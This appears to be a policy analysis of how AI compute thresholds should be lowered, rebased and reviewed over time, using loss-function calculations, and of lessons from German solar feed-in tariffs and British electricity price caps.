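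The 2024 estimate of an 8-month halving time corresponds to a yearly factor of 2.83, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. A normal distribution for the logarithm of the factor, centred on 2.83 with a standard deviation of 0.273, fits this roughly. The 80th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.842 standard deviations above the median, so

ln a = 1.040 + 0.842 × 0.273 = 1.27

and a is about 3.6. If the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP, five cuts at that rate bring it to 1.8 × 10^23, about 3.2 times lower than the 5.5 × 10^23 on the central schedule. The fit is only rough because the published interval extends further above the central estimate than below it, even in logarithms. A distribution fitted to the upper half alone would give a factor of 3.7 and a threshold 3.8 times lower.

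If setting the threshold too low is four times as bad as setting it too high, the rule gives the 20th percentile of the true factor, which is about 2.2, and the threshold falls only to 1.7 × 10^24. Two regulators who agreed on the evidence but disagreed about which error is four times as bad would therefore have thresholds that differ by a factor of ten after five years.

| Cost of too high to cost of too low | Percentile of the true factor | Annual factor | Threshold after five years (FLOP) |
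|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20th | 2.2 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Equal | 50th | 2.8 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| 2 to 1 | 67th | 3.2 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 to 1 | 80th | 3.6 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 10 to 1 | 91st | 4.1 | 8.9 × 10^22 |
| 100 to 1 | 99th | 5.3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |

The adjustment reduces the expected loss by a useful amount when one error is much worse than the other. By Christoffersen and Diebold's formula, a regulator who considered one error four times as bad as the other but kept to the central schedule would incur an expected loss 42 per cent above the minimum.

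All these factors depend on how wide the uncertainty is, and the 5-to-14-month interval may be too narrow. When Ho and colleagues pooled the results of their ten best-performing equations in 2024, the median halving time was 7.8 months, almost the same as before, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months means a yearly factor of 256. A regulator who legislates a high percentile rather than the median may have to take that figure into account.

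Anson Ho's own later guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. If the logarithm is again normally distributed, the 80th percentile is a factor of about 29 a year, which would cut a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^18 in five years. A single A100 chip running at its rated speed could do that much computation in about four and a half hours. With uncertainty that wide, the rule produces a threshold that no regulator could enforce. The rule also assumes that each further tenfold error does as much harm as the last, which is hard to believe once the threshold covers almost every model.

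### A loss that grows exponentially

For some harms, each doubling of an error may cost more than the one before. A common way to represent this is LINEX, short for "linear-exponential", a loss function that Hal Varian introduced in a study of property valuation, *A Bayesian approach to real estate assessment* (1975). It rises almost exponentially on one side and almost in a straight line on the other. For a compute threshold,

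cost = b × (e^(c × d) − c × d − 1)

where d is the logarithm of drift, b sets the scale and c sets the asymmetry. A positive c makes a threshold that is too high the more expensive error.

The formula is easiest to read when c = 1, because e^d is then the drift itself. The cost of a threshold that is far too high grows roughly in proportion to its drift, while the cost of one that is far too low grows only with the logarithm of the drift. Being too high costs 1.6 times as much as being too low when the threshold is off by a factor of 2, 3.9 times as much when it is off by a factor of 7.6, and 17 times as much when it is off by a factor of 58.

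To find the best margin, suppose the regulator lowers the logarithm of the threshold by m below the central schedule. If the true factor is constant but its logarithm has a standard deviation of s, then after n years d has a mean of −m and a variance of n² × s². For a normal distribution, the expected cost is

b × (e^(−c × m + c² × n² × s² / 2) + c × m − 1)

This is smallest when the exponent is zero, which gives

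m = c × n² × s² / 2

*Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (Zellner, 1986) gives the same result in general form, as half the variance times the asymmetry parameter. Under the quantile rule, the margin is a multiple of the standard deviation, n × s, so it grows with n. Under LINEX, it is a multiple of the variance, so it grows with n².

The table compares the two margins for s = 0.273, with a loss ratio of 4 to 1 for the quantile rule and c = 1 for LINEX. Each figure is how many times lower the threshold should be than on the central schedule.

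| Years | Quantile rule | LINEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 41 |

Under LINEX, the best threshold is less cautious for the first six years and much more cautious after that. The best annual factor also depends on how far ahead the regulator aims. To reach the best threshold after one year, the regulator would divide by 2.9. To reach it after five years, the factor would be 3.4 a year, and after ten years, 4.1 a year. To have the best threshold every year, the regulator would have to divide by a larger factor each year, even though the true factor never changes.

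If the only errors were independent yearly deviations from a known trend, the variance would grow with n instead of n², so the margin would grow with the square root of n under the quantile rule and with n under LINEX.

When c = −1, setting the threshold too low is the more harmful error, and the best threshold is exactly the mean of the correct thresholds, which was well above the median in the earlier calculations. A regulator who sets the threshold at the mean is therefore acting as if the harm from setting it too low grows in proportion to how many times too low it is.

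LINEX depends heavily on the most extreme possibilities. Farmer and Lafond show that when forecasters must estimate the size of yearly shocks from a short record, their errors follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal one. With five years of data, this makes little difference to the quantile rule, moving the 80th percentile from 0.84 to 0.94 units above the centre. But it makes the expected LINEX loss infinite for every schedule, because the loss rises faster than the probability falls. The worst a real threshold can do is miss every model, and that harm is finite, so a regulator who wanted to use LINEX would have to cap the loss. The best margin would then depend partly on the cap.

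### Choosing the cost ratio

In principle, a regulator could get the ratio by asking people who know the costs. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, asked an estate agent what each of a series of pricing errors would cost and fitted curves to the answers. With a linear loss, overpricing a house cost about 1.5 times as much as underpricing it by the same amount. For a house with a predicted price of $111,195, the linear curve implied a reduction of $2,030, a quadratic curve $1,211 and a LINEX curve $740, although all three were fitted to the same agent's answers. The choice of curve hardly mattered in that case, because ignoring the asymmetry altogether raised the expected loss by no more than about 3 per cent.

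The harm from a wrong compute threshold is much harder to assess, and the people best placed to judge it disagree. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that compliance burdens could leave the market to a few powerful companies. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so it has a stake in the answer. MIRI's fear of catastrophe suggests giving far more weight to the opposite error, a threshold that covers too few models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) illustrates decisions about releasing a model by treating an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That figure is an assumption, and a threshold that only triggers a report would probably justify a lower ratio.

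A regulator who doesn't know the ratio of losses from the two errors can compare the consequences of getting it wrong. Suppose the ratio is either 4 to 1 or 1 to 4. A schedule built for the wrong ratio has an expected loss 2.8 times the minimum, while the central schedule, which uses the median rate, is 42 per cent above the minimum either way. If the two ratios are equally likely and the stakes are the same size in both cases, the two errors have equal expected losses and the median rate is the best choice. A regulator therefore needs some confidence about which error is worse to justify a cautious rate, but doesn't need to know the exact ratio.

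The calculation can also be reversed to find the relative weight of the two errors that a chosen rate implies. On the 2024 interval, dividing by 3 each year implies that a threshold that is too high is 1.4 times as bad as one that is too low. Dividing by 2 implies that being too low is nearly nine times as bad as being too high. Keeping the threshold fixed would imply a ratio of about 14,000, which suggests that people who want this have a different aim. Transformer, for example, favours a threshold that slowly rises so that only a handful of the largest developers have to comply. That aim can't be expressed as a ratio between the two errors, because both are measured against a constant level of capability.

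At a ratio of 4 to 1, a cautious schedule has an 80 per cent chance of cutting too fast, by design, so it will usually look wrong in hindsight. Zellner argues that a biased forecast can be rational when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. He was writing about economic forecasters, whom researchers had accused of irrationality because their errors leaned one way. But he adds that one can't tell from past errors alone whether a forecaster chose the bias deliberately, made a mistake or worked in an unusual period. It would help if a regulator published its central estimate and its margin separately, so that others could check the estimate without mistaking the margin for an error.

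### Costs that jump

Both loss functions are smooth, but some harms would arrive all at once. Barnett writes that the threshold must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. A threshold that is too high might do little harm before that point but could do enormous harm just after it.

Suppose such a model needs ten times as much computation as the correct threshold, so the rule misses it only if the threshold is more than ten times too high. With s = 0.273, the central schedule has a 5 per cent chance of being that much too high after five years and a 20 per cent chance after ten. Dividing by 3.6 each year instead reduces these chances to 0.6 and 5 per cent. A regulator who wanted to keep the chance below 1 per cent would need no margin for the first three years, a margin of a factor of 2.4 in the fifth year and a factor of 57 in the tenth. This path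 is very different from the quantile rule's, and calculating it requires knowing how much computation a dangerous model needs.

Costs can also jump on the other side, for instance when a falling threshold first reaches university labs. If both sides have jumps, moving the threshold slightly either way may raise the expected cost even though a much larger move would lower it. The regulator would then have to compare whole schedules, because the balancing argument behind the quantile rule can identify only the best threshold nearby.

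The Institute for Law & AI points out that an outdated threshold can err in both directions at once, covering large models that have proved manageable while missing smaller ones that deserve attention. No choice of loss function removes this problem, because a more cautious rate would bring in more of the small models but still cover the large ones that no longer need oversight.

### A margin in the rate or in the level

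A regulator can add caution by dividing by a larger factor each year or by starting from a lower threshold. Raising the annual factor from 2.83 to 3.56 gives a margin of 1.26 at the first cut, which grows by a factor of 1.26 each year. Dividing the starting threshold by 3.2 and then cutting by 2.83 a year gives a constant margin of 3.2. The two thresholds are about equal after five years.

The table shows their errors if the true factor turns out to be at the centre or at either end of the published interval.

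| True factor | Where the margin is | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Level | 4.9 too low | 29 too low | 270 too low |
| 1.8 | Rate | 2.0 too low | 29 too low | 860 too low |
| 2.8 | Level | 3.2 too low | 3.2 too low | 3.2 too low |
| 2.8 | Rate | 1.3 too low | 3.2 too low | 9.9 too low |
| 5.3 | Level | 1.7 too low | 7.2 too high | 160 too high |
| 5.3 | Rate | 1.5 too high | 7.2 too high | 52 too high |

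If the regulator is unsure only about the true factor, a margin in the rate works better than a margin in the level, because it grows at the same pace as the uncertainty. A level margin of 3.2 is larger than needed at first and too small later. Over a short period, though, a smaller level margin does nearly as well as a rate margin. At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, the best single level margin for a five-year schedule is about 1.8, and its total expected cost is only about 9 per cent higher than that of the best rate margin.

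That is a small disadvantage to accept for a margin that stops growing. A schedule written for five years may stay in force for ten if nobody replaces it. By then, a margin in the rate would have lowered the threshold almost tenfold, even if the central estimate had been right, while a one-off margin would still have lowered it only by a factor of 1.8.

A margin in the level also helps when the right starting point is uncertain. Legislators don't know exactly how capable a model must be before it deserves scrutiny, and a mistake about this makes the threshold too high or too low by the same factor every year.

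A regulator who is unsure about both the starting threshold and the rate needs a smaller margin than the two separate margins multiplied together, because the two errors will sometimes cancel. Suppose the starting threshold is typically off by a factor of 3, independently of any error in the rate. At 4 to 1, the starting error alone would call for a margin of 2.5, and the rate error alone for 3.2 after five years. Multiplying these gives about 8. But the variances of the two errors add, so the standard deviation of the combined error is smaller than the sum of their standard deviations, and the right margin after five years is only about 4.4.

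## How rebasing limits the error

A cautious annual factor changes which error is more likely, but if the factor is wrong, every cut still adds to the error. To rebase, the regulator measures how much computation the chosen capability now takes and resets the threshold to that figure. This removes the accumulated error and leaves only the error in the measurement.

### The procedure

1. Fix a reference capability. When the rule takes effect, the regulator chooses a set of tests and a pass mark that a model right at the threshold would just reach. Neither changes afterwards.
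2. Measure the requirement. At each reset, the regulator estimates the least training computation with which a developer can now reach the pass mark.
3. Reset the level. That estimate becomes the new threshold, even if it is higher than the old one.
4. Re-estimate the rate. The fall in the requirement since the start, spread evenly over the years, gives a new estimate of the true factor, g.
5. Resume the cuts. The regulator divides the new threshold by the new factor each year until the next reset.

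*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a compute threshold for pausing AI development. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger because some risks are unknown, but recommends them for calibrating the threshold over time. *Article XIII* of a draft treaty accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency test models trained within the treaty's limits, partly to see whether those limits need revising.

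Measuring the requirement is the hardest step. In a study of the EU threshold for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider it prohibitively expensive for a regulator to run its own experiments, but ask whether enforcement authorities could at least set aside money for a few targeted ones. Testing released models and taking the smallest training run among those that pass would be cheaper. This gives only an upper bound, because a smaller run that nobody has tried might also be enough. Errors in the compute figures tend to lower the estimate, because the smallest figure may be an underestimate.

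Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training computation. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of that speed they reached. The other uses the formula 6 × N × D, where N counts only the active parameters. In a comparison they cite, the two methods differed by at most a factor of 2, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Chips typically reach 20 to 60 per cent of their peak speed during training, so an outsider who knew everything else and guessed 35 per cent could be wrong by a factor of 1.7.

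The regulator should also test models with the best post-training available. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to reflect what finished systems such as ChatGPT can do, and suggest a possible safety buffer of about a factor of ten for later post-training improvements. Regular resets would allow a smaller buffer, because it would only have to cover improvements made before the next reset.

The calculations below combine all these problems into a single number, the measured requirement divided by the true one. They assume the measured requirement is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is probably optimistic for a regulator who relies on outside estimates.

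A threshold that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, because developers of models near the correct level already have to report them. If the threshold is too high, the models that matter are below it, and the regulator may know little about them. A second, lower threshold with lighter duties would help, such as the 10^22 FLOP at which *Article IV* of the draft treaty starts to require advance reports.

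### Resetting the level and correcting the rate

In the main example, the regulator cuts the threshold by a factor of 3 each year when the true factor is 2. After the third cut, the threshold is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while the correct figure is 1.25 × 10^25, 3.4 times as high. Suppose the regulator discovers this soon after the cut and can measure both the requirement and the true factor exactly.

| Action after the third cut | Threshold at year 5 (FLOP) | Error at year 5 | Error at year 10 |
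|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 × 10^23 | 7.6 too low | 58 too low |
| Rate correction only | 9.3 × 10^23 | 3.4 too low | 3.4 too low |
| Rebasing only | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.25 too low | 17 too low |
| Both | 3.1 × 10^24 | None | None |

Rate correction stops the error from growing but leaves the existing error permanently. Rebasing removes the existing error, but each later cut by a factor of 3 multiplies the error by 1.5. Rebasing alone is therefore better for the first three years after the reset. The two are equal at year 6, and rate correction alone is better after that.

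A regulator who finds that a threshold is several times too low may correct only its level, because that error is more visible than the error in the yearly factor. The threshold would then look right on the day of the reset and be wrong again a year later.

### How often to reset

Regular resets can keep the error within bounds even if the regulator never corrects the rate. The table shows the error just after the last cut before each reset, assuming that the schedule divides the threshold by 3 each year and that every measurement is exact.

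| Years between resets | True factor 2 | True factor 6 | True factor 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 too low | 2 too high | 5.3 too high |
| 2 | 2.25 too low | 4 too high | 28 too high |
| 3 | 3.4 too low | 8 too high | 152 too high |
| 5 | 7.6 too low | 32 too high | 4,300 too high |

These are the worst errors if the true factor is 2. With the faster rates, the threshold is even further from its correct value on the day before a cut. The regulator can also let a reset replace the cut due that year, which divides the worst error by 1.5 in the main example. With resets every five years, the worst error would then be a factor of 5.1 instead of 7.6.

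The calculation can also start from the largest error the regulator will accept. The error grows by the same factor each year, so

longest interval in years = ln(tolerated error) / |ln(g / a)|

If the regulator will accept a threshold up to 3 times too low or too high, and each cut multiplies the error by 1.5, the longest interval between resets is 1.099 / 0.405, or 2.7 years. If the measurement used for the reset may itself be wrong by a factor of 1.5, only a factor of 2 is left for drift, and the interval falls to 0.693 / 0.405, or 1.7 years. With annual cuts, the regulator would have to reset after every second cut in the first case and after every cut in the second.

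Nobody knows g in advance, so the interval between resets has to suit the worst rate that the regulator considers plausible. The 8-month estimate has a range of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so a schedule based on its central figure could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.9 a year. With frequent small cuts and the same tolerance of 3, the regulator would need to reset every 21 months, or every 13 months after allowing for the measurement error. If the schedule instead uses Anson Ho's guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50, it could be wrong by a factor of up to 5 a year, and the regulator would need to reset every 8 months, or every 5 months after allowing for the measurement error.

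### Published advice on review intervals

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend reviewing thresholds at least every year. They point out that a control can become too loose when an old technology turns out to be riskier, or too strict when the controlled item is available on the open market. One possible model they mention is the US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the responsible agency must review at least every two years.

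Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year, and optionally after a new development. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models are and the evidence on efficiency. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months, and more often if progress speeds up. Lennart Heim is an author of all three works, so the different intervals hardly reflect a dispute between rival groups.

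By the calculation above, an annual reset is just frequent enough if the 8-month estimate and its interval are right. With Ho's wider range, even two resets a year would be slightly too few. Drift alone would require a reset every two months only if the schedule were off by a factor of about 64 a year.

But a review doesn't have to end in a reset, and frequent reviews catch jumps sooner. A jump of 7.2, like the one estimated for the transformer, would exceed a tolerance of 3 on the day it took effect. With annual reviews, the threshold could stay that far off for a year. A regulator could check for signs of a jump every couple of months and carry out the full measurement once or twice a year.

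It also helps to set the review interval in law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of American federal agencies, which were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval to follow. All the agencies said periodic reviews had led to substantive improvements at least some of the time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that the proposals also call for periodic revision as algorithms improve.

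### Why the reference should stay fixed

Suppose the regulator resets the threshold every year, and each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others. If every measurement uses the original tests and pass mark, the newest one replaces the one before, so the typical error just after a reset is a factor of 1.5 in the tenth year, as it was in the first.

Because tests go out of date, the regulator might instead use new ones each year, estimate how much less computation this year's models need than last year's for the same score, and adjust last year's threshold by that amount. If each comparison is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the errors accumulate as random yearly misses do, to a factor of 2.5 after five years and 3.6 after ten. If they all err in the same direction, for instance because test questions keep ending up in new models' training data, the error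 reaches a factor of 7.6 after five years and 58 after ten, and the yearly resets would not have reduced it.

Linking doesn't accumulate error if the regulator calculates each change from two measurements against the same reference. Last year's measurement then ends one comparison and starts the next, so its error cancels. Error accumulates when each comparison introduces a new error.

A fixed set of tests can remain a useful reference even after most models pass it, because the regulator only needs to know how small a training run can still pass, not how the leading models rank. Leaked questions are a greater danger, so the regulator should keep some of them secret. If it has to replace the tests anyway, it can run the old and new ones side by side for a year. One such change that is off by a factor of 1.5 raises the typical error of every later reset to a factor of about 1.8.

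The law article discusses the related idea of defining the threshold in "effective compute" for a base year, much as governments adjust a sum of money for inflation. For example, a rule might set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP by 2023 methods. Someone would still have to measure how much computation by today's methods matches that figure. As the article points out, there is no agreed way to do this, and the answer depends on the performance measure the regulator chooses.

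### Estimating the new rate

When two measurements are close together, their errors affect the estimated rate more than the level. If the true factor is 2 a year and each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5, two measurements a year apart give an estimate that is typically off by a factor of 1.8, so anything from 1.1 to 3.5 would be unsurprising. Spreading the same errors over three years reduces the typical error in the yearly rate to a factor of 1.2, and over five years to 1.12. The regulator should therefore set the level from the latest measurement but estimate the rate over a longer period, although that estimate will respond slowly if progress speeds up.

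The two estimates also share an error. Suppose the starting threshold was exactly right, but the measurement after the third cut is 1.5 times too low. The regulator resets the threshold to 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.25 × 10^25. The same mistake makes progress look faster than it was, so the new annual factor is 2.3 instead of 2. By year 5, the threshold is 2.0 times too low. Keeping the factor of 3 after the same reset would have been worse, leaving the threshold 3.4 times too low.

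### Closing part of the gap

If the regulator doesn't fully trust its measurement, it can move the threshold only part of the way. Suppose that in the main example it keeps dividing by 3 and closes half of the logarithmic gap after every cut. The threshold is too low by a factor of 1.22 after the first reset, 1.36 after the second and 1.43 after the third. The error after each reset approaches 1.5. At that point each cut raises the error from 1.5 to 2.25, and the reset brings it back to 1.5, because the square root of 2.25 is 1.5.

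In general, if the regulator closes a share k of the gap each year, the lasting error just after each reset is

1.5^((1 − k) / k)

Moving part of the way also averages the measurement errors over several years. The table shows both effects. The last column gives the typical error from measurement alone, after that error has levelled off.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Lasting error from the wrong rate | Typical error from measurement |
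|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.5 |
| Three-quarters | 1.14 too low | 1.37 |
| Half | 1.5 too low | 1.26 |
| A quarter | 3.4 too low | 1.17 |

Combining the two columns by adding their squared logarithmic errors gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5 for full correction, 1.41 for three-quarters and 1.6 for half. Partial correction therefore helps little while the annual factor is wrong. It works much better when the annual factor is also corrected, because the lasting error then disappears and only the benefit of averaging remains.

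Closing half of the gap at each reset works less well after a sudden jump. If a breakthrough makes the threshold 7.2 times too high, it is still 2.7 times too high after one reset and 1.6 times too high after two. A regulator who worries most about missing a dangerous model might close the whole gap when the threshold measures too high and half of it when it measures too low, though the threshold would then usually be somewhat too low.

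### Caps, floors and notice

A cap limits how far one reset can move the threshold, so a single bad measurement can't distort it much. Measurements can be wrong, as some entries in Scher's early data were.

Suppose a reset can change the threshold by at most a factor of 2. After the third cut in the main example, the regulator can raise the threshold only from 3.7 × 10^24 to 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still 1.7 times too low. If it resets again after each later cut, the threshold is 1.3 times too low after the fourth and correct after the fifth. But a cap must be larger than the error that builds up between resets. If the true factor is 16, each cut by 3 leaves the threshold another 5.3 times too high, and a capped reset removes only a factor of 2. After five years the threshold would be about 135 times too high despite yearly resets. A rule could avoid this by lifting the cap when two measurements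 in a row show the same large gap.

A floor is a level below which the threshold never falls. Sastry and colleagues want compute rules to exclude small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy and avoid giving governments too much control. The draft treaty's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP works as a floor, although the treaty's technical body could change it. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would reach that floor at the ninth cut if it fell threefold each year, and at the fourth if it fell sixteenfold.

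Once the threshold reaches its floor, resets can't lower it further, even though the correct threshold keeps falling by a factor of g a year. Barnett warns that rules based on computation may eventually become unworkable, so this problem could arise even without a floor. Sastry and colleagues think governments may need to rely more on tools other than compute governance if risky training becomes possible on consumer hardware. A legislator who sets a floor should therefore decide in advance what will replace the threshold when it reaches the floor.

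Developers also need notice before a reset brings them under the rule. According to Erben and colleagues, leading training runs usually last two to four months, and a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the main run begins whether it will cross the threshold. Five months' notice would let nearly all runs already under way finish under the old threshold. Over those five months, twofold annual progress reduces the compute requirement by a factor of 1.33, so the regulator should divide the measured figure by 1.33 to set the new threshold. If the regulator wrongly assumed threefold progress, it would divide by 1.58, and the new threshold would start too low by a factor of 1.18.

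In an emergency, five months may be too long. According to the law article, Congress could let an American agency issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards. Under *Article III* of the draft treaty, as in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, emergency changes made for security reasons would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved them. If the council couldn't agree within 24 hours, it would decide by majority vote. This route would mostly be used to lower thresholds, because a threshold that is too low is rarely a security risk.

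### Resets that raise the threshold

In the main example, the correct reset more than triples the threshold, so some developers no longer have to comply. The reset only restores the capability level that legislators originally chose, but it can look like a concession to industry.

If resets could only lower the threshold, as a legislator might therefore want, they couldn't correct an overshoot. They would also cause one, even if the annual cuts were exactly right, because a measurement that was too low by chance would lower the threshold and later accurate ones couldn't raise it. With yearly resets and measurements typically off by a factor of 1.5, the threshold would typically be too low by a factor of 1.6 after five years and 1.9 after ten.

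Some proposals to raise thresholds have a different purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as methods improve. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

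Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right figure for its capability level in 2023 and the true annual factor was 2. Two years later the correct threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^24, and the figure Erben and colleagues recommend would have been 40 times too high. They could reply that they never meant to hold capability constant, but a regulator that does can't raise the threshold to reduce its workload while leaving the reference capability unchanged, because the next reset would bring the threshold back down. If it decides that models at the reference level are harmless, it should choose a harder pass mark and measure the compute needed to reach it.

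### What a reset cannot undo

Rebasing changes which models the rule covers from then on, but it can't undo the work of developers who already met duties that should never have applied to them. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, about 15 new models a year fall within each tenfold range of computation. In the main example, an uncorrected schedule would wrongly cover about 40 new models over five years. Correcting only the rate after the third cut would reduce this to about 32, rebasing alone to 16, and both together to 8. Developers would have released those eight before the first reset, so only an earlier reset could have spared them the duties.

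When the threshold has been too high, the models it missed are already in use. If a developer runs its model only on its own servers, a regulator can still require it to evaluate the model, add safeguards or withdraw it. This is much harder once the parameters are public. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers used one chip and 200 dollars to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters anyone could download. Although Meta had invested in safety testing before the release, the altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. If a regulator finds that a dangerous model with public parameters was below the threshold, a reset can bring the next one under the rule, but existing copies will remain in circulation.

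## What happened to other limits adjusted by formula

Outside AI, governments have tied several limits to technical progress and then had to reset them. Germany cut its payments for new solar power by a set percentage each year, and Britain adjusted its cap on electricity charges each year using an efficiency factor. The United States had no written formula, but it repeatedly raised the speed above which an exported computer needed a licence, based on forecasts of the computer market.

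### German payments for solar power

A feed-in tariff is the price that utilities must pay for electricity from a renewable installation. Germany lowered the rate for new solar systems every year because it expected panels to get cheaper. In June 2008, the German parliament (the Bundestag) approved a new schedule. According to BMU (2008), a paper from the federal environment ministry, a system built on open ground in 2009 would earn 31.94 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rate for new systems would fall by 10 per cent in 2010 and 9 per cent a year from 2011. These cuts correspond to an assumed factor, a, of about 1.1 in the notation used for a compute threshold.

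Solar systems became cheaper very quickly from 2009, as Grau (2014) describes in *Responsive feed-in tariff adjustment to dynamic technology development*, and far more people built them than the German government had planned for. Grau's *Responsive Adjustment of Feed-in Tariffs to Dynamic PV Technology Development* gives the target as 3.5 gigawatts of new capacity a year. Germany added about 7.5 gigawatts in 2010 and again in 2011.

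The government reacted in March 2010, 21 months after the vote and only two months after the first scheduled cut. The cabinet agreed to lower the rate for new systems by a further 15 per cent on average from July (Vogel 2010, *Germany Cuts Solar Subsidy*). Wind-Works' *Germany to Raise Solar Target for 2010 and to Adjust PV Tariffs* lists the cuts in the parliamentary bill as 16 per cent for rooftop systems, 15 per cent for most systems on open ground and 11 per cent for those in commercial and industrial areas.

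As well as cutting the tariff, the bill linked the rate of later cuts to installed capacity. For 2011, the normal cut of 9 per cent would grow by one percentage point for each gigawatt above 3.5, up to a maximum of 13 per cent once installations passed 6.5 gigawatts (pv magazine, 2010). The magazine calculated that with the maximum cut, a new system on ordinary open ground would earn 21.0 cents in 2011. The 2008 schedule would have paid 26.2 cents, about a quarter more, after only two annual cuts.

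Even 21 cents was probably too high, since installations in 2011 were again about twice the target. Part of the problem was the cap on the cut, because missing the target by 4 gigawatts could add only four percentage points to the next year's cut. For 2012 the bill raised the penalty to three points per gigawatt, so the same miss would produce a cut of 21 per cent. In January 2011 the Federal Environment Ministry's *Environment Minister Röttgen* (2011) also announced a joint proposal with the solar industry's association to bring forward cuts of up to 15 per cent to the middle of the year.

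By June 2012 the government had adjusted the tariff several times. In *Targeted Support for New Photovoltaic Installations Requires Flexible and Regular Adjustments*, Grau (2012) modelled the market for solar systems of up to 30 kilowatts and favoured adjusting the tariff every two months according to the volume installed.

Installation volume is hard to use as a guide for setting the tariff, however, because developers hurried to finish projects before each cut, leaving fewer for the following months. Someone who took the rush as proof of an excessive tariff would cut too far. The shift in timing also makes it hard to tell how far the later cuts overshot. Installations did eventually drop, but that could mean that the tariff was too low, that developers had already built the best projects, or that they no longer trusted the policy to last.

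The tariff also affected the costs it was meant to track. Hoppmann, Huenteler and Girod, in *Compulsive Policy-making*, find that the problems German legislators had to fix often came from unforeseen technical developments that earlier versions of the policy had caused. A schedule based on past price trends would not account for progress that the schedule itself encouraged.

Electricity customers bore most of the cost, because utilities passed the payments on to them. Each rate cut applied only to systems that started operating on or after its date. Owners who had connected their panels earlier kept the old rate, so a reset stopped new overpayments but did not reduce existing ones.

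### British electricity charges

Britain's formula capped the annual rise in a privatised company's average charge at the rate of inflation, measured by the Retail Price Index (RPI), minus X, a percentage that stood for expected gains in efficiency. If X is 3, charges must fall by 3 per cent a year after inflation. The regulator fixed X for several years and then reviewed it. An error in X compounds like an error in a, but is usually much smaller.

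Stephen Littlechild proposed this formula for British Telecom in 1983 and later became the electricity regulator. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (2024), he describes how he reset the caps for the 12 regional companies that distributed electricity in England and Wales. He is defending his own record but is frank about what went wrong.

The government had set the first caps itself, for five years from April 1990. It wanted the companies to invest and attract buyers, so it let charges rise by an average of 1.3 per cent a year above inflation. In June 1991 one company reported profits 31 per cent higher than its sale prospectus had forecast. The following March a parliamentary committee called for an early review.

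Littlechild refused, even though the error was by then fairly obvious. Under a fixed cap, a company has an incentive to find savings because it keeps them until the next review. That incentive weakens if the regulator takes the profits away as soon as they appear. He now thinks he should probably have arranged an early price reduction or a payment to customers, which he believes would have done little damage to the incentive.

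The table shows how the main proposals divided the correction between the level of charges and the yearly rate, after inflation.

| Cap or proposal | One-off cut | Yearly change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Government's cap, 1990–95 | None | Up 1.3% on average |
| Companies' own plans, early 1994 | None | No change on average |
| Littlechild's letter to companies, April 1994 | 24–40% | Down 3% |
| Published proposal, August 1994 | 11%, 14% or 17% | Down 2% |
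| Revised control, from April 1996 | A further 10–13% | Down 3% from 1997 |

One of Littlechild's colleagues worked back from the August proposal and calculated that the first cap should have reduced charges by 1.5 per cent a year. The government had therefore misjudged the yearly rate by 2.8 percentage points, enough to leave charges about 15 per cent too high after five years, which is roughly the amount the one-off cut removed.

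Littlechild could have achieved the same revenue reduction by changing only the rate, with X set at about 5.5 to 7.5. The telecoms and water regulators had preferred gradual reductions of this kind. But charges would have stayed too high in the early years and ended up too low for the companies to cover their costs. Similarly, if a compute threshold started too high and the regulator corrected only the rate, the threshold would stay too high in the early years and end up too low.

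The public judged the proposal almost entirely by its rate, X. The heads of the official consumer committees complained that "X is only 2", and Littlechild couldn't persuade them that an immediate cut of 11 to 17 per cent was worth more to customers than a higher X.

Share prices made the proposal look even weaker. The April letter had deliberately used the lowest conceivable costs as an opening position in negotiations. Someone leaked it, and investors then expected something harsher than the August proposal, so shares in the companies rose by 8 to 10 per cent when he published the proposal. The press took this as proof that he had been too lenient.

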